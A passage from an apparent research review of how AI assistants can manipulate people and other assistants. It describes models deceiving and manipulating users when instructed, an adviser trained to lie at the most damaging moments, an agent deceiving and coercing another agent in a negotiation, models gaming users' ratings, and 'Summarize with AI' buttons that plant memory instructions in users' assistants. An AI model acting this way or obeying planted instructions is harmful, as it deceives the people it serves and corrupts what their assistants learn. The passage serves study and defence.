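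On public policy, the model used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when not. Yet Akbulut and colleagues often found no significant difference in how many people the two versions persuaded. These results suggest that a rule against lying, which would have prevented the message about the closed lake, might not prevent Marta's assistant from changing Tom's mind with a one-sided selection of facts.

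### A real choice of book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers to pick an e-book from a real catalogue. Participants could then keep the book or exchange it for a dollar. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so somebody unaffected by promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

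| How people shopped | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with a model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with the model told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

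Sales talk from the model had a much larger effect than putting sponsored books first, which made little difference. All five models were about equally good at sales talk. The warning and labels reduced the effect by less than 6 percentage points, which could have been chance. Hiding the intent made the model less persuasive but also harder to catch.

Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, so on average those books suited readers no better than the others, and the extra choices came from the promotion. An assistant that learned its user's taste from such choices would be learning partly from the sponsor's influence. No assistant in the experiment was learning from its users.

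Asking these readers to confirm their choices would have caught few of the mistakes. People who had talked to a persuasive model kept their book instead of taking the dollar about as often as other participants did. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points. However, only about a third of participants had preferred the book to a dollar before that, so few can have cared much about it, and Tom would probably care more about missing a week of swimming.

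### Advice without a hidden goal

An ordinary conversation with a model doesn't necessarily change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers. The average donation was £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

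People nevertheless rated the model as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers. When asked for its own decision outside a conversation, the model gave the whole £97 to the charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers did. Maier and colleagues attribute the difference to the model adapting to the person it was talking to.

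Ordinary advice can have unintended effects. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. The model's advice favoured whatever each person was already inclined to do, yet on average people's choices became more alike. An assistant that learned from such choices could overestimate how similar its users' preferences are, which is the error built into a false shared value prior.

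### A manipulator that learned when to lie

In the experiments with hidden goals, the researchers told the model what to aim for. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) instead trained an agent to work out when lying would do the most damage. Teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with an AI adviser. In each round, they discussed their answers and divided points among themselves and the adviser according to whose answer they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right.

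For the first ten rounds, the adviser answered correctly about three quarters of the time. After that, it chose in each round whether to lie, using a model of how people's trust changes when they see mistakes. A lie could lose the team points immediately, but it also made the students less likely to believe the adviser later. When it lied, it supported the team's most accurate member in a round where that member was wrong.

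The researchers tried two models of trust on 25 teams. The adviser significantly lowered the teams' scores when it used a neural network trained on earlier players. With a simpler model from psychology, the drop was smaller and could have been due to chance. The students gradually stopped trusting the adviser, but only after it had lost them points.

The game revealed the right answer after every round, which helped the students notice bad advice and gave the adviser the information it needed to plan. Tom gets no such feedback. If he spends the week in the hills, he may never find out that people were swimming in the lake.

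All these experiments also differ from Marta and Tom's story because the manipulator was an adviser that people had been given to work with, while Marta's assistant is an outsider whose message Tom could ignore. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a stranger's agent would succeed.

### Going straight to the other assistant

If Marta's assistant can talk to Tom's assistant, it may be able to influence that assistant instead of Tom. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested this with a scheduling task in which two language models negotiate a meeting time for their users. One model, the influencer, earned one point for the time its user liked best, half a point for a time its user could accept, and nothing if the time was bad for its user or the models failed to agree.

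The researchers told the influencer either to negotiate fairly or to use deception, persuasion without lies, or coercion with tools that could penalize the other side. They tested 18 pairs of models, running each pair 100 times under each instruction. When told to negotiate fairly, the influencer got its preferred slot only 2.7% of the time.

| Influencer's instruction | Got its preferred slot | No meeting |
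|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Deception raised the influencer's average score by about 0.28. The score rose in 15 of the 18 pairs and fell in none. Persuasion and coercion also won the preferred slot far more often than fair negotiation did, but many negotiations ended without a meeting. The preferred slot scores half a point more than an acceptable one, and no meeting scores half a point less. With persuasion, winning the preferred slot and ending without a meeting were almost equally common, so the average score barely changed.

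Many of the breakdowns happened when the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise that the influencer rejected. Coercion also had a shorter turn limit, which may have made its failures look more common.

In the reconstructed vaccine game, Marta's assistant did better by threatening Tom's assistant than by threatening Tom, unless his assistant was harder to pressure than he was. The models in the scheduling test often resisted pressure but were easy to deceive. A manipulator would have good reason to lie to such an assistant directly. The manipulator would have more reason to go through Tom if his assistant checked strangers' claims but accepted Tom's.

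The target's assistant already knows which slots suit its user, so this test does not involve a learned reward. The influencer gains by changing what the assistant believes about the situation or what it will agree to. Nothing in the test carries over to a later meeting, whereas a false belief about Tom's tastes would carry over to later holidays.

### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

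Microsoft researchers examined links in emails over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to change what real users' AI assistants remembered (*Manipulating AI memory for profit*, February 2026). The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services.

The prompts were typically behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". When a person clicks it, their own assistant opens with a prefilled request to summarize the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this, it may favour the company weeks later, when the person has forgotten the click. All the prompts came from real businesses, including one that sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools that make it easy to add such buttons to a website.

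The case corresponds to the four parties as follows.

| In the problem Ward described | In Microsoft's cases |
|---|---|
| Marta (H_M), whom the manipulator serves | A company that wants recommendations |
| Marta's assistant (A_M), the manipulator | The company's button or link |
| Tom (H_T), the human target | The person who clicks |
| Tom's assistant (A_T) | The clicker's own assistant |
| Tom's feedback | A request that arrives as if the person had typed it |
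| What Tom's assistant learns | A saved note that the company is trustworthy |
| Marta's gain | More recommendations or citations |

The button is only a loose example of this kind of manipulation. The manipulator is the company, since a button doesn't choose actions or respond to incentives. The button also sends the same words for everyone who clicks it, so the words carry no information about what a particular person wants, much as in Ward and colleagues' theorem about a manipulator whose choice does not depend on the target.

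More importantly, the company bypasses the person's judgment. Tom sincerely asks for the hills because he has come to believe that the lake is closed. Someone who clicks the button wants a summary and may never form an opinion of the company. The planted words reach the assistant through the user's channel, like the pasted passages in the tests of CAPTURE, but the user would probably disown the words if they saw them.

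Microsoft also counted attempts, so its figures don't measure how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or how many recommendations changed as a result. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time. Its example of a finance chief who signs a multi-year contract on a poisoned assistant's advice is hypothetical. If the company really is the best choice, a saved note does the person no harm, and the case is not manipulation under the 2022 definition.

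### How long a planted memory lasts

A planted instruction matters more the longer it lasts. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measures how planted instructions persist in five memory systems that developers can add to an AI agent. The agent carries out a series of tasks, such as sending messages or making payments, each in a separate session. Early on, it comes across one planted instruction while using a tool. The researchers then track whether the system stores the instruction and later retrieves it, and whether the agent acts on it.

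With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, four of the systems stored some form of the instruction in about 98% of runs, and the fifth did so in 61%. The agent then acted on it in 8–21% of later tasks, depending on the system. Even when the instruction came up, the agent acted on it at most about a quarter of the time, so successful storage alone is a poor guide to the eventual harm. When the researchers adapted the planted text to each system, the share of later tasks in which the agent acted on the instruction rose to 9–46%.

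In longer runs, with up to 60 sessions and a mixture of tasks, the effect faded in four of the five systems. It persisted in Letta, which always keeps some memories in the model's context. The Letta agent still acted on the planted instruction in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions after reading it.

Planted memories had much less effect when the system already held a long history. Yang and colleagues repeated the test after filling each system with about 50 harmless earlier conversations. The agent acted on the planted instruction in at most about 5% of later tasks, and with Letta it never did. In most systems, the planted memory was retrieved less often because there were many others to retrieve. In Letta, the existing memories may have kept the instruction from becoming one of the memories the agent always sees.

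These results suggest that new users are more exposed than people whose assistants have months of history with them. But a low rate per task can still add up. With one system, Memora, the agent acted on the instruction at least once in 45% of runs even after the long history.

The benchmark measures what happens after the assistant reads a planted instruction by itself, without any person having to believe or repeat it. A specific instruction may also fade differently from a general note that Tom prefers hills, which would be relevant every time he planned a holiday.

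### Defences and memory controls

Microsoft says that it filters out known attacks, separates users' instructions from outside content and monitors for new patterns. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce attacks reported earlier. Separating instructions from outside content is harder when a user's click submits a company's words as the user's own.

Users of Microsoft 365 Copilot can also view its saved memories, delete individual ones or turn the feature off, and Claude has similar controls. Microsoft advises people to check these memories, delete any they don't recognise, and ask the assistant to explain any suspicious recommendation and give its sources. Organisations that use Microsoft's security products can search their emails and Teams messages for links that contain such prompts.

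Inspecting memories works only if people look and can recognise what doesn't belong, and Microsoft warns that users may not realise anything is wrong. Deleting one entry may not be enough, because in Yang and colleagues' tests, planted content sometimes spread into new memories as the agent kept working.

The controls would help Tom less than they would help someone who had clicked a button. That person could easily spot a note praising an unfamiliar company in their list of memories. Tom's note records a preference for the hills that he really did express, so he would have no reason to delete it until he learned the truth about the lake.

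*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) combines two automatic checks: a stricter policy on what an agent may save and a screen that reviews each memory before the agent uses it. In the paper's experiments, the combination sharply reduced the success of planted memories and left the agent almost as useful. Both checks look for harmful or misleading content from outside, such as hidden instructions in an email, and Tom's own request for a cottage in the hills contains none.

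### The steps nobody has tested together

There appears to be no published experiment in which an agent learns to influence a person, that person's own assistant learns from what the person then says, and the agent's user benefits. Several studies come close to parts of this setup.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, deliberately changed the feedback people gave to a reward-learning system while trying not to change their true preferences. People compared pairs of short drives by a simulated vehicle, which lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. The vehicle might have earned more points so far in one drive but made better decisions in the other. Two people who cared about the same things could therefore disagree about which drive was better, because one judged the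 points and the other the decisions.

A learning method relies on an assumption about how people judge, and if that assumption is wrong, the method may learn the wrong reward function. The researchers tried showing people the relevant figures, training them to judge in a certain way, and rewording the question. Each change moved people's answers closer to at least one pattern that a learning method might rely on.

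This is good evidence that somebody can change people's feedback without changing what they want. But the purpose of the experiment was to make the learned reward more accurate, and it included no manipulator and no assistant working for the person. A manipulator might use similar methods to make the reward less accurate, for example by getting people to judge drives in a way the learner did not expect.

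Musaffar and colleagues' trivia game offers another partial test. They gave language models the record of each game, including the students' discussions and the AI adviser's answers, and asked the models to divide the points. The models were therefore drawing conclusions partly from the words of people the adviser had tried to mislead, and they also scored worse in the rounds where it attacked. However, they saw the adviser's false answers directly, so the results don't show how much of the damage came through the students. The models were also judging who was right about a trivia question, not learning what anyone wanted.

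The full sequence does appear in descriptions of possible threats. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025) describes a car with one AI agent that talks to the passenger and another that plans the driving. An outsider could use the first agent to mislead the passenger. That agent would then record the passenger's distorted wishes, and the second would plan around them. The plan could pass a safety review because it matched what the passenger had said. The paper presents this as a scenario and includes no measurements of it. A broader overview, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), lists people who use their agents to manipulate other people and outsiders who manipulate agents as separate problems. Marta's assistant would be doing both, because it would manipulate Tom and, through him, his assistant.

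Nobody has shown that an agent rewarded only for its own user's results would discover that it could gain by changing what another person's assistant learns. In the scheduling task, the researchers told the model to deceive, persuade or coerce. Language models have learned to game their own users' ratings without being told to, but those ratings were used to train the same models, not another person's assistant.

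It is also unclear how much of the influence on a person would reach their assistant. Someone who picks a sponsored book might tell their assistant that they love the author, or might never mention the book. The assistant might treat Tom's request as applying only to one week in July, or it might save a general preference for hills that would affect his later holidays.

Multiplying the 61% of readers who picked a sponsored book by the 8–21% of later tasks in which an agent acted on a planted memory would not fill this gap, because the readers were talking to the shop's own adviser and the planted memories were instructions from a stranger. A sincere request from Tom might be much more likely than a stranger's instruction to change what his assistant does. CAPTURE followed most genuine changes in what users wanted but few ordinary attacks, and a well-deceived person's request looks genuine.
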